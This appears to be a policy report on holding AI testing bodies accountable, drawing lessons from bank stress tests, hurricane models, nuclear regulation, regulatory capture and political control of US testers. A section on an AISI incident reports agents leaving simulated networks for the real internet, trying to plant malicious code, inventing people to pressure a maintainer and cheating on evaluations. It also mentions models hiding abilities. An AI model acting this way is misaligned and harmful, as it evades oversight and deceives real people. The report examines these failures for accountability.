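The Fed ran the 2026 test on its existing models while it considered comments on the new ones, which were due by 21 February 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology*, 2026). In February it decided to leave each bank's buffer unchanged through 2027, so that new buffers could come from models that reflected the comments (FindKnowDo, *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*). Barr dissented, arguing that the buffers were already outdated and that leaving them unchanged was exactly the stagnation that public comment on the models would cause (*Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, 2026). In the June results, the largest banks' capital fell by less than in any test since 2020, but *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that this had no effect on their buffers.

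Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed adopted the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. The rules follow the proposal closely. Bao (2026), writing in Chinese in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, adds that from 2028 the Fed will average each bank's last two annual results. The Fed expects the rules to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing the overall level. Averaging will make planning easier, but it will also slow the response to real danger. A bank whose result rises from 3% one year to 5% the next will need a buffer of only 4%, and will have another year before the full increase applies.

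Barr cast the dissenting vote. Another critic, the former Fed official Christopher Appel, wants supervisors to stop using the test to set capital and instead use it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses and challenging banks' assumptions. Supervisors could then change the test freely, and a bank would gain less by gaming it. But supervisors would have to persuade the bank to act on the results or find another legal power to make it do so.

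### Florida's commission and its public hurricane model

Hurricane Andrew cost insurers about $15 billion in 1992 and bankrupted roughly a dozen of them. Insurers had based their prices on a few decades of claims, a period when severe storms seldom hit heavily populated parts of Florida. After Andrew, they turned to simulation models from private firms, and many asked to raise their prices. The models were trade secrets, so state officials had no good way to tell whether the increases were fair.

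In 1995 the Florida Legislature set up the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology. Its dozen or so members include a statistician, a meteorologist, a structural engineer, an actuary and a consumer advocate. An insurer can use a hurricane model to justify its prices only if the commission has accepted that model. The commission publishes standards for every part of the calculation, from storm frequency to the damage that a given wind does to a given roof. The modelling firm runs prescribed tests, such as estimating losses for identical imaginary houses across the state. A team of specialists then visits the firm for several days to examine its data and code before the commission votes. The firm can discuss its trade secrets in closed session, so parts of the models are not public.

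The commission has sometimes prevented a disputed change from affecting prices. After the destructive hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005, Risk Management Solutions, one of the main modelling firms, replaced the long-run average of hurricane activity with a five-year forecast. This raised expected losses in Florida and along the Gulf coast by around 40%. The commission continued to require the long-run average for price filings. No major hurricane struck the United States in the next five years. Five years is too short a time to prove the forecast unreasonable, but homeowners would have paid for it at once. The commission didn't control the companies that insure the insurers, however, and when they used the higher forecast, some of the cost could still reach homeowners.

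Reviewing a model can show that its methods are reasonable, but not what losses another reasonable model would predict for the same houses. The state therefore paid Florida International University, working with other universities and federal hurricane scientists, to build the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model. Work began around 2000, the model came into use in 2006, and the commission accepted it in 2007. Development cost a few million dollars. The state has since budgeted roughly $600,000 to $1 million a year to run and improve the model.

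When an insurer asks for higher prices, the state's Office of Insurance Regulation can send the university the insurer's policy data, including each home's location, age and construction. Suppose the insurer's private model puts the average hurricane loss at $1,200 a year per home and the public model puts it at $900. The office can then look for the cause of the difference, though the difference alone doesn't show which model is right. The office may find that the private model treats every roof of unknown age as old. The insurer then has to defend that choice or change it. Without the public model's estimate, officials might not have known that the choice mattered.

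The office and insurers have used the public model in this way hundreds of times. State law also requires Citizens, the state-backed insurer for people who can't find private cover, to consider the model's results when setting prices for wind cover. Smaller insurers can pay to have their policies analysed with the model.

Models that meet the same standards can produce loss estimates that differ by tens of percent for the same set of homes, and by more in a single county. The public model's estimate isn't always the lowest, and there is no good evidence that it is generally the most accurate. Only about 40 major hurricanes have struck Florida since the 1850s, so the historical record is consistent with several reasonable estimates. Claims from a new storm can show whether a model converted wind into damage correctly, but they show very little about how often such storms will come.

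Another state body, the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, which covers part of insurers' largest losses, deals with this uncertainty by combining several accepted models. Its actuaries have given the most weight to the middle results. Suppose five models estimate average yearly losses at $3.0, $3.6, $4.0, $4.5 and $6.0 billion. With weights of 5%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 5%, the combined estimate is about $4.1 billion. If the highest estimate rose by $1 billion, the combined estimate would rise by only $50 million. One faulty or biased model, private or public, therefore does little harm, but an error shared by all five would still distort the combined estimate.

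### California's wildfire model

California is following a similar path but is at a much earlier stage. For years, it barred insurers from using wildfire models to set prices and required them to use past losses instead. After several large insurers stopped selling new home policies, the state changed its rules at the end of 2024. Insurers may now use models that the Department of Insurance has reviewed if they commit to covering more homes in areas at high risk of fire.

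A group led by California State Polytechnic University, Humboldt, drew up a plan for a public wildfire model, and in October 2025 the governor signed a law, SB 429, to support its development. By then the department had completed its first reviews of private models, and the public one did not yet exist. Florida's public model also came into use about a decade after the commission began its work. A regulator that starts its own model only after companies are using the technology will probably have to judge the first cases without one.

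### The nuclear regulator's accident codes

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its own computer programs, called codes, for simulating reactor accidents. An operator that wants to run a reactor at higher power has to show that the reactor would still survive a serious accident, such as a broken pipe that lets the cooling water escape. The thin metal tubes that hold the uranium fuel must stay below 1,204°C. The operator or its fuel supplier calculates their peak temperature with its own code. For important or unusual applications, NRC staff may enter the reactor's design into their code, simulate the same accident and compare the two temperatures.

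Regulators test these codes against experiments because there have been so few real disasters. From the late 1970s to 1985, the US government ran a small reactor in Idaho called the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility, where engineers deliberately drained the cooling water and measured what happened. Regulators and research bodies in around 30 countries share the NRC's main codes and help to test them, which spreads the cost and makes it more likely that somebody will find a mistake.

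In one case, the NRC's fuel code included an effect that several suppliers' older codes, which the NRC itself had approved, still left out. Uranium fuel conducts heat less well the longer it has been in a reactor, so older fuel is hotter in the middle and has more stored heat to release if the cooling water is lost. Experiments had made this clear by the 1990s. Because the suppliers' codes left it out, the temperatures they calculated could be too low.

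The NRC warned the industry in 2009 and again in 2011. In early 2012 it demanded information from about a dozen plants that used one supplier's methods. Operators had to recalculate their peak temperatures, and some accepted tighter limits on how much power the hottest parts of the reactor could produce. The NRC's own code had made it easy to spot the missing effect and estimate its size. But even with the better model, the NRC was slow to revisit approvals it had already given, and more than ten years passed between the experiments and the new limits.

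### What carries over to frontier models

The NRC checks commercial nuclear power stations without owning one. It uses computer codes that simulate them and data from a small reactor that the government could risk damaging. The nearest equivalent in AI is a good set of tests and some small research models. Building a public frontier model would be more like building a full-size power station to inspect the others.

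Regulators of banks, hurricane insurers and reactors can check a company's prediction directly by making a second estimate of the same loss or temperature. The overseer of a frontier model needs to check the company's claim about what the model can do, and could adapt Florida's method of running an insurer's own data through a different model. If a company reports that its model solves 3% of a set of hacking tasks, the overseer can give the model the same tasks with the overseer's own tools and instructions. A score of 12% would show that the company's test had missed some of what the model can do.

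Plosser and Santos's comparison could be useful too. When a company, a government testing body and a private checker all test the same model, someone should record whether the company's figures are consistently the lowest. If the company's figures were unbiased and equally likely to fall above or below the government's, they would be lower on all six of six separate tests only about 1.6% of the time. Six low results wouldn't prove dishonesty, since the government's testers might be better at elicitation, but they would be a good reason to stop relying on the company's figures. However, a frontier company releases only a few models a year, so there would be far fewer results to compare than the thousands of loans that banks provided.

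AI overseers can't wait for losses as bank regulators can, but before a model's release a testing body could at least record what it thought the model could do, then compare that six months later with what users had got it to do. This would reveal some underestimates with fairly little effort. It would miss abilities that criminals kept secret, and it wouldn't work for models that were never released outside the company.

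The case for secrecy is stronger in AI than it was for the Fed. A bank has to buy and sell loans to exploit a published equation, but an AI company can raise its score just by training on published questions, and may do so by accident if they appear in text collected from the internet. It could also hide a dangerous ability by training the model to fail the questions that test for it. Florida's arrangement of public standards and confidential inspection by outside experts seems a better guide. Overseers could also borrow the Fed's precaution of fixing the balance sheet before publishing the scenario. A company would hand over a fixed version of its model before learning anything about the test, and would have to submit it again after any major change.

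The Fed took eleven months to get from its proposal to the final rules, which would be too slow for AI. AISI estimates that the length of hacking task models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, which would mean about fivefold growth in eleven months. An AI regulator that had to consult the public on every new test would soon be in OFHEO's position, applying a published test to products that had since changed. It could still consult on the standards, such as which harms count and how much risk is acceptable, and leave its testers free to change the tests.

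Florida can maintain its hurricane model for about $1 million a year because the behavior of hurricanes doesn't change every few months. Renting chips for the final training run of the larger Apertus model would have cost about 15 times as much, and that model was already well behind the frontier. Even if governments never train a large model themselves, a testing body has to keep replacing its tests as AI models improve, so the older regulators' budgets are a poor guide to what AI oversight will cost.

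The consequences of a test also affect how hard companies fight over it. Banks went to court over the Fed's equations because the results directly determined how much capital they had to hold. If a hacking score automatically delayed a release worth billions of dollars, AI companies would have just as much reason to challenge every task and scoring rule. Appel's alternative, in which the result starts an investigation, would leave testers freer to change their methods. It would also give officials more discretion and companies more reason to try to influence them.

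## How regulators fail: capture, political control and their own mistakes

Officials are hard to supervise when their judgments depend on knowledge that few other people have. A government testing body might report that a new model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. The public would read the same sentence whether the claim was true, the testers had trusted the company too readily, a minister had removed an awkward finding, or the tests were poor. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need the testers' skills and their access to the model, and the government created the testing body because so few people had them. Many people with those skills work for the company being tested or for its competitors.

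Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Under political control, the government of the day steers the regulator's findings or decisions. A regulator under no pressure from industry or government can still make mistakes, and there may be nobody else who can spot them.

### How an industry captures its regulator

In 1971 the economist George Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Dickinson (2026) uses this idea in *Law Proofing the Future* to argue against new AI laws, on the grounds that the largest technology companies would shape them.

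The theory depends on who has enough at stake to act. A rule might cost 100 million households $10 a year each and bring five companies $200 million a year each. Few people would spend an afternoon fighting a rule to save $10 a year. But a company could spend $20 million on lobbying and expect to come out ahead within a year if that raised the rule's chances by more than ten percentage points. Stigler's evidence included the weight limits American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, which tended to be lower where trucks competed more directly with railways.

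A captured regulator may be too strict rather than too lenient, as the truck limits suggest. A compulsory audit that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1% of an AI company's revenue if that revenue is $20 billion, but would bankrupt a rival with revenue of $15 million. The large company may therefore support the requirement. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem by exempting smaller developers.

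Capture also comes in degrees. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* uses a distinction from *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation. Under weak capture, regulation still helps, but less than it should. If accidents would cost the public $10 billion a year with no regulator and $4 billion with a good one, a weakly captured regulator might reduce the cost to $7 billion. A strongly captured one might raise it to $11 billion by keeping out a company with a safer product. Abolishing the regulator makes sense only under strong capture, since abolishing a weakly captured one would cost the public another $3 billion a year.

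Carpenter and Moss also set a demanding standard for proving capture. A critic has to say which policy would have served the public, show that the regulator moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry acted to bring this about.

Companies can capture a regulator without bribing anyone. They can overwhelm officials with documents or send only the favourable ones, and officials who can't check the material end up basing their decisions on the industry's evidence. Officials may also come to think of a company's staff as colleagues, defer to their status or feel loyal to people they have known for years. Some will hope to work for the company later.

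In *Island Operating Company et al.* (2010), the US Interior Department's inspector general described social and career ties between oil companies and inspectors in the Louisiana office of the Minerals Management Service, which inspected offshore oil platforms. The office's manager said that almost all of its inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms. Some had accepted hunting trips and sports tickets from companies they inspected. One inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with the company, and recorded no violations. Those inspection reports may have been accurate, but the conflict of interest meant nobody could rely on them.

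The evidence on officials who move from regulators to industry is mixed. Von Knebel cites research suggesting that companies often prefer to hire officials who were tougher than average, perhaps because toughness is a sign of competence. Other research found that commissioners who later joined the industry became more favourable to it in their last year in office. Both findings could be right if officials first build a reputation for competence and try to please future employers only when they are about to leave. The main danger would then be officials who are already looking for another job, like the inspector in Louisiana.

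### Whether AI companies have captured their testers

AISI is exposed to most of these influences. It relies on companies to supply unreleased models and switch off the models' safeguards, and several of its early research leaders came from those companies. It also has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Rather than refuse access, a company that disliked AISI's last report could deliver its next model a week late and blame its engineers. Von Knebel argues that understaffed regulators are the most likely to become dependent, which would make the US centre, with its 20 to 30 staff, more vulnerable than AISI.

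There is little evidence so far that companies have captured either body. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. In September 2026 AISI also published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. A captured tester would have had good reason to withhold that result. These publications show that AISI is willing to embarrass the companies, but they don't reveal what it may have left out.

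Companies also have little to gain from capturing either body, because neither can block a release and companies can ignore their warnings. If Congress passed the MONITOR Act and made releases depend on government approval, a single favourable decision could be worth billions of dollars, and a tester's present record would be weak evidence of how it would behave then.

The clearest sign of industry influence on AI policy comes from a European Commission expert group that wrote AI ethics guidelines but didn't test models. Only four of its 52 members were ethicists. According to von Knebel, the group dropped proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens because industry representatives wanted a more positive vision. This partly meets Carpenter and Moss's standard, since the industry asked for a change and got it. But the group could only advise, and the EU later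 banned some uses of AI by law, including certain kinds of social scoring. That law doesn't cover military systems.

### Political control of the US centre

A government can control its testers without altering any test results. It chooses their director, sets their budget, decides whom they report to and can stop them from publishing. In 2026, the Trump administration used most of these powers over the US centre, then called CAISI.

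In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of its hostility towards Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports instead that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department picked someone else. Either way, the centre lost a director with recent experience at two frontier companies before the work had really begun.

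The replacement was Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during the first Trump administration, MeriTalk reports. Fall left in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed to Axios that Fall had resigned (*Scoop*, 2026) and made Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, acting director. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026) wrote in one paragraph that Fall had resigned and in another that the White House had reportedly ousted both directors. If a member of Congress looking into the matter gave both accounts, the public has little chance of knowing why Fall left.

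Meanwhile the centre was becoming less open. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation, Transformer reports. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was one of the officials who gave the instruction and that the centre was expected to keep testing models internally. But in July the centre and AISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

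Members of both parties objected. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy. Budd (2026) supported the administration's efforts to protect infrastructure but asked it to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", because its reports helped researchers and made businesses aware of insecure Chinese models. In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of the House, asked why the centre had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the administration's own AI plan, the centre was supposed to study both and, "as appropriate", publish what it found.

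Khanna's question exposes a weakness in the most obvious defence of the halt, which is security. A detailed account of what a model can hack might help an attacker, so there are good reasons to withhold some of it. It is much harder to see how an attacker would benefit from learning that a Chinese chatbot avoids certain political subjects.

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. The Commerce Secretary had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News.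 An informal arrangement is harder to supervise than a formal one, because if a finding disappears, the Commerce Department and the White House can each say the other was responsible.

Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding. Critics quoted by ABC News worry that findings could be altered or muted to please the technology industry, which would combine political control with capture. Whatever the motive, the halt in publishing has already kept some findings from the public. Testers may also describe unwelcome results more gently without being told to, after seeing one director leave within days and another within months.

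### The argument for being close to the president

According to ABC News, some people think the move could help the centre, because working closer to the president could give it more prominence and perhaps more money.

Events earlier in 2026 support them. Transformer reports that the centre was only peripherally involved when the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable. Its staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall was briefed on its abilities, but presidential advisers and cabinet members made the decision among themselves. The centre mattered more at the end of the Fable ban, when a test by the Commerce Department's AI laboratory helped bring the model back. A White House official told The Information that the centre's leaders needed to be nearer to the decisions because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Keeping them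 in the department wouldn't guarantee neutrality either, since the department's main mission is to promote economic growth.

Britain's AISI shows that a testing body can be close to those in power and still be useful. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency. According to Transformer, these links help explain why AISI has more influence across government than its American counterpart.

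But AISI has kept publishing, so outsiders can compare its findings with what ministers did. The American officials were moving closer to the White House while the public saw less of their work. The move might still bring them money and influence, but by early November the centre had no permanent director and had not resumed its regular reports. President Trump had also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal efforts to maintain American leadership in AI. An official with that task may not welcome a finding that a leading American model is unsafe.

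### When AISI's own test went wrong

AISI has had fewer political troubles, but it made a serious mistake in July 2026 while comparing two simulated computer networks by asking seven models to break into them. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that some of the AI agents turned to the real internet instead of the simulated targets.

AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, and had switched off the companies' safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The agent also sent harmful files and messages to real people. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

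| Model | Runs | Runs with actions beyond the task | Such actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went beyond its task in about 21% of its runs, but that is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. One agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs influenced each other. In some runs, an error in the task description also led the agent to believe there was no legitimate solution.

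The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, the alert might have come later. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. It also halted related tests and disabled internal access to the most capable models.

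AISI had some warning that its precautions were out of date. On 21 July it had reported cheating by models in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving a stranger, but it shows that a model will try routes its testers didn't intend. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It also hadn't told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, as Pinsent Masons notes in its summary of the technical report.

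AISI itself disclosed the incident and announced changes. It is restricting internet access in its simulated networks and will require staff to justify any access they grant. It is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. It will also design tests on the assumption that a model may go beyond its task, and will run extra checks that the task can be solved as intended.

The first outsiders to look into the incident had a stake in it. GitHub, which hosted the targeted project, confirmed that the agents had broken its rules and helped to clean up. OpenAI published an account of its models' part in the incident, and Anthropic said it planned to assess the Mythos 5 transcripts. Both companies have a reason to stress that the test conditions were unusual. AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident independently, but the scope of the review was undecided at the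 time. METR also depends on AI companies for early access to models, but it had no part in the test.

The incident report did not settle whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people, and AISI described its early evidence as mixed. Clearer instructions might be enough to prevent a repeat if the agent thought the maintainer was fictional, but the problem is more serious if it knew he or she was real. In October, AISI published a further study of why Mythos 5 attempted the attack.

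Private testers made similar mistakes. Anthropic found four incidents in evaluations that one outside partner had built. The testers told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. On 29 July, the day after AISI's discovery, the testing company Irregular told OpenAI about another incident involving OpenAI's models. So handing the tests to licensed private checkers wouldn't have removed this danger.

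### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority made a damaging mistake with its own prediction model, which it used to look for errors and fraud in childcare benefit claims. The model was trained on past claims that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and from 2013 it gave each new claim a risk score. Officials checked the highest-scoring claims by hand, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that nobody told them why a claim had scored highly. For more than two years, the score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the Dutch data protection authority later ruled discriminatory.

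Even a fairly good model of this kind will flag many honest people. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and the model flags 5,000, including 1,200 of the fraudulent ones. It has found 60% of the fraud, but 76% of the claims it flagged are honest. An official who treats a high score as evidence of guilt will be wrong about most of them.

The tax authority also applied the law harshly. A parent who had received €12,000 but couldn't prove one payment of €500 might have to repay the full €12,000. Thousands of families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. The government first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected. By 2025 nearly 70,000 people had applied for redress, and the authorities had recognised around 40,000 as victims. Basic payments of €30,000 to each victim come to €1.2 billion, before any further compensation. The model was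 only part of the cause, since officials found many of the families by investigating whole childminding agencies at once.

The people who should have stopped the tax authority were slow to do so. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of parents, but the highest administrative court kept accepting the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, the tax authority, parliament itself and the courts. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

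### When protection against one failure causes another

A government could try to prevent capture by barring its testing body from hiring anyone who had worked for an AI company in the previous two years. The recruits would be more independent, but their knowledge of training methods would be several generations of models out of date. They would probably miss more hidden abilities and rely more on the company's own explanations, so the ban would reduce capture through job moves but increase capture through information. Restrictions on later employment have a similar drawback, as von Knebel expects them to put off some good candidates. For a centre as small as the American one, a long ban would probably do more harm than good.

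Distance from ministers, however, makes a regulator less accountable to voters. A director with a fixed term and a protected budget could publish a finding that embarrassed the president, but could also delay a harmless model for months or persist with a bad test, and voters would have no way to remove them. If AISI's agents had seriously hurt someone in July, Parliament would rightly have expected a minister to answer for it.

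In the Dutch case, political control contributed to the harm but also helped to remedy it. After news of organised benefit fraud in 2013, politicians demanded tougher action, and officials provided it. More independence might have helped the tax authority resist. But elected politicians also eventually exposed much of the harm and gave up their posts over it, which they could do because ministers were responsible for the tax authority's actions.

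Correcting even an obvious mistake can have side effects. Attackers can use the whole internet, so a testing body that cuts its agents off from it may underestimate what a model can do for criminals. AISI hopes to keep its tests realistic while limiting what agents can reach, but it will have to measure how much of a model's ability the tests miss because of the new restrictions. That is difficult to do without giving some agents the access that caused the trouble in July.

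## Ways to hold the regulators to account

If AISI needs someone to check its new safeguards, somebody also has to check the checker. The worry can be set out in four steps:

1. Anyone with power may misuse it unless somebody watches them.
2. Whoever watches them has power too.
3. So every watcher needs another watcher, without end.
4. No country has an endless supply of watchers, so at some point nobody is watching.

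The economist Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), gives several reasons why the regress of guards watching guards can stop. Some people behave honestly with nobody watching, and well-run societies try to appoint them as judges and rulers. Voters can act as the top-level guardians by voting out politicians who tolerate corrupt officials. As few as three guards can also watch one another in a circle. Guard 1 protects the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3.

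Hurwicz adds the condition that watching has to make the other guard truthful. Suppose an official gains G by hiding a bad test result, loses L if caught, and has a chance q of being caught. A self-interested official stays honest only if q × L is greater than G. If L is ten times G, the chance of being caught has to be above 10%. If the auditor can't see or understand the test records, q is close to zero, and no realistic penalty makes up for that.

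Guards who watch each other in a circle can also settle into mutual silence. A guard who cheats will probably be caught if the others are honest. But if they all cheat, nobody reports anybody, and a guard who turns honest only loses the gain from cheating. One guard who is always honest can fix this. If guard 3 reports every lapse by guard 2, guard 2 has to watch guard 1 properly, and guard 1 then has to watch guard 3. This works only if the honest guard is competent enough to notice lapses and no one person can dismiss all three.

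Voters pay attention to AI. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterm elections partly over concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys mentioned in a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. But voters can't use an election every two years to tell a testing body that its hacking test was too easy. Somebody first has to explain the technical failure in terms that voters can judge.

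Campaigners have focused more on overseeing AI companies than on overseeing the regulators. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked the Senate for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits of AI companies. They wanted states to keep the right to add their own rules, but proposed no other check on the federal body that would hold the new powers.

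### Separating the builder from the judge

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. By the 1960s critics were complaining that the commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment were too weak, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power eventually agreed that different agencies should do the two jobs. On 11 October 1974 President Ford signed the law that split the commission (official history by Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy took over promotion.

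Separating the regulator from the agency that runs the programme removes one cause of capture, because finding a fault no longer embarrasses the regulator. Outsiders can check the separation without technical knowledge by looking at an organisation chart to see whether the two have the same boss. However, both agencies need engineers, who may bring their old attitudes with them. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old outlook of promoting nuclear power still influenced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

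A split also doesn't protect a regulator from the president. Under an executive order, the NRC is revising 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. Legislators wrote to its chairman, Ho Nieh, to question whether the NRC had properly assessed the changes' combined effect on safety (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They asked for its staff's formal objections and an account of what its expert advisory committee had done. *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (Acharya, 2026) reports that Nieh defended the agency's autonomy but said regulators had to license reactors faster because demand for power was growing.

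A regulator can still use evidence from government bodies that help develop the technology it judges. In October the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finalised a rule that lets companies applying to build commercial reactors use test data from government demonstration programmes, Newsroom America reported. The rule avoids repeating expensive tests, but it means the regulator relies partly on data from departments that want the reactors to succeed.

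### Protecting officials from dismissal

For 90 years, American law let Congress protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal except for reasons such as neglect of duty or misconduct. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the president may dismiss at will the commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). Similar protections at dozens of other agencies are now in doubt.

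Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to the people. This resembles Hurwicz's appeal to voters, except that the president is the only link between voters and the regulator. That link is weak for a technical agency, because a voter casts one vote on everything the president does, and a president in a second term won't face the voters again.

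Some protection from dismissal survives. On the same day, the court sided with a governor of the Federal Reserve whom President Trump had tried to dismiss. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) explains that the ruling was narrow and rested on the administration's failure to let her argue her case. The Congressional Research Service adds that the court upheld the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history, which a new AI agency couldn't claim.

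A body that only tests models may have a better case for protection from presidential dismissal than one that licenses them. The Supreme Court treated making rules for private parties, deciding cases against them and suing them as executive power, and a testing body does none of these. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Roberts also accepted that not every office Congress creates has executive power, though his examples were courts and the Federal Reserve. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes him as saying that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions. Protected testers would therefore probably be safest inside the legislative branch, but no court has decided the question.

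Congress can also require more than a simple majority for a commission to act. Suppose an AI commission has five members, three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes. Those three then have to persuade one of the other two. If the president dismisses the other two, the commission can't act until the Senate confirms a replacement. Until then, companies can't release new models if the law requires the commission's approval, but if the law allows release unless the commission objects, the commission can't block dangerous models.

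Protection from dismissal helps only against political control. It does nothing about capture or honest mistakes.

### Giving legislators their own experts

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to get technical advice without depending on the executive branch. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the office. It had roughly 140 permanent staff and consulted panels of outside experts. It had produced about 750 reports and was costing a little over $20 million a year when Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

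The best-known dispute involving Congress's Office of Technology Assessment was over missile defence. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, wrote in a paper for the office that the prospect of a near-perfect space-based shield was too remote to guide policy. The Defense Department demanded that the office withdraw the paper. The office asked outside experts to review the paper, then stood by it. A legislature with no experts of its own would have had trouble telling whether the department's objections were sound.

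Major studies often took well over a year, which would be far too slow for frontier models. At AISI's latest estimated rate, the length of the hacking tasks that models can handle would grow about 14-fold in 18 months. A modern office would need a few people who could read a testing body's report within days and know what to ask, though they wouldn't need to be able to run the tests themselves.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, took over some of the work. It began publishing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. The Congressional Research Service also advises members of Congress, and fellowship programmes place technologists in their offices.

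Members also still rely on informal help. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators. The guests were to include the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. At the Senate's 2023 forums, by contrast, executives had discussed which rules they could accept. Leaving the companies out reduces the industry's influence, but a briefing doesn't give senators staff who can question CAISSI about its next test.

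### Reviewing decisions in court

A company can ask a court to overturn a decision to block its model. For 40 years, judges had to accept an agency's reading of an unclear law if that reading was reasonable. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what the law means. Judges still defer more to agencies on facts and technical judgments, where they mainly ask whether the agency considered the evidence and gave a sensible explanation. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to defer especially when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

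Suppose a law allows an agency to block any model that gives attackers "meaningful help", and a company challenges the agency's decision in court. The judge would decide whether "meaningful help" includes help already available in a library. The judge would largely defer to the agency on which test to use, such as one in which the model completed 12% of hacking tasks. But the agency might lose if it had ignored a second test in which the model completed 3%. The judge wouldn't need to be able to run either test, because the company's experts would have a strong incentive to point out the contradiction.

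Courts are fairly good at catching an agency that punishes a company for political reasons or blocks a model without explaining why, but much worse at catching one that is too lenient. A company losing millions of dollars a day will sue, but someone who fears a wrongly approved model usually can't show the personal injury that American courts require. Judges also rarely review a decision not to enforce a law. An agency that expects lawsuits only from companies may approve doubtful models to avoid being sued, which would make regulatory capture worse.

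Some powers are largely shielded from court review. American export-control law exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court. The administration used export controls against Anthropic's Fable model, so the company would have had few of the usual legal arguments if it had sued.

### Auditors and inspectors general

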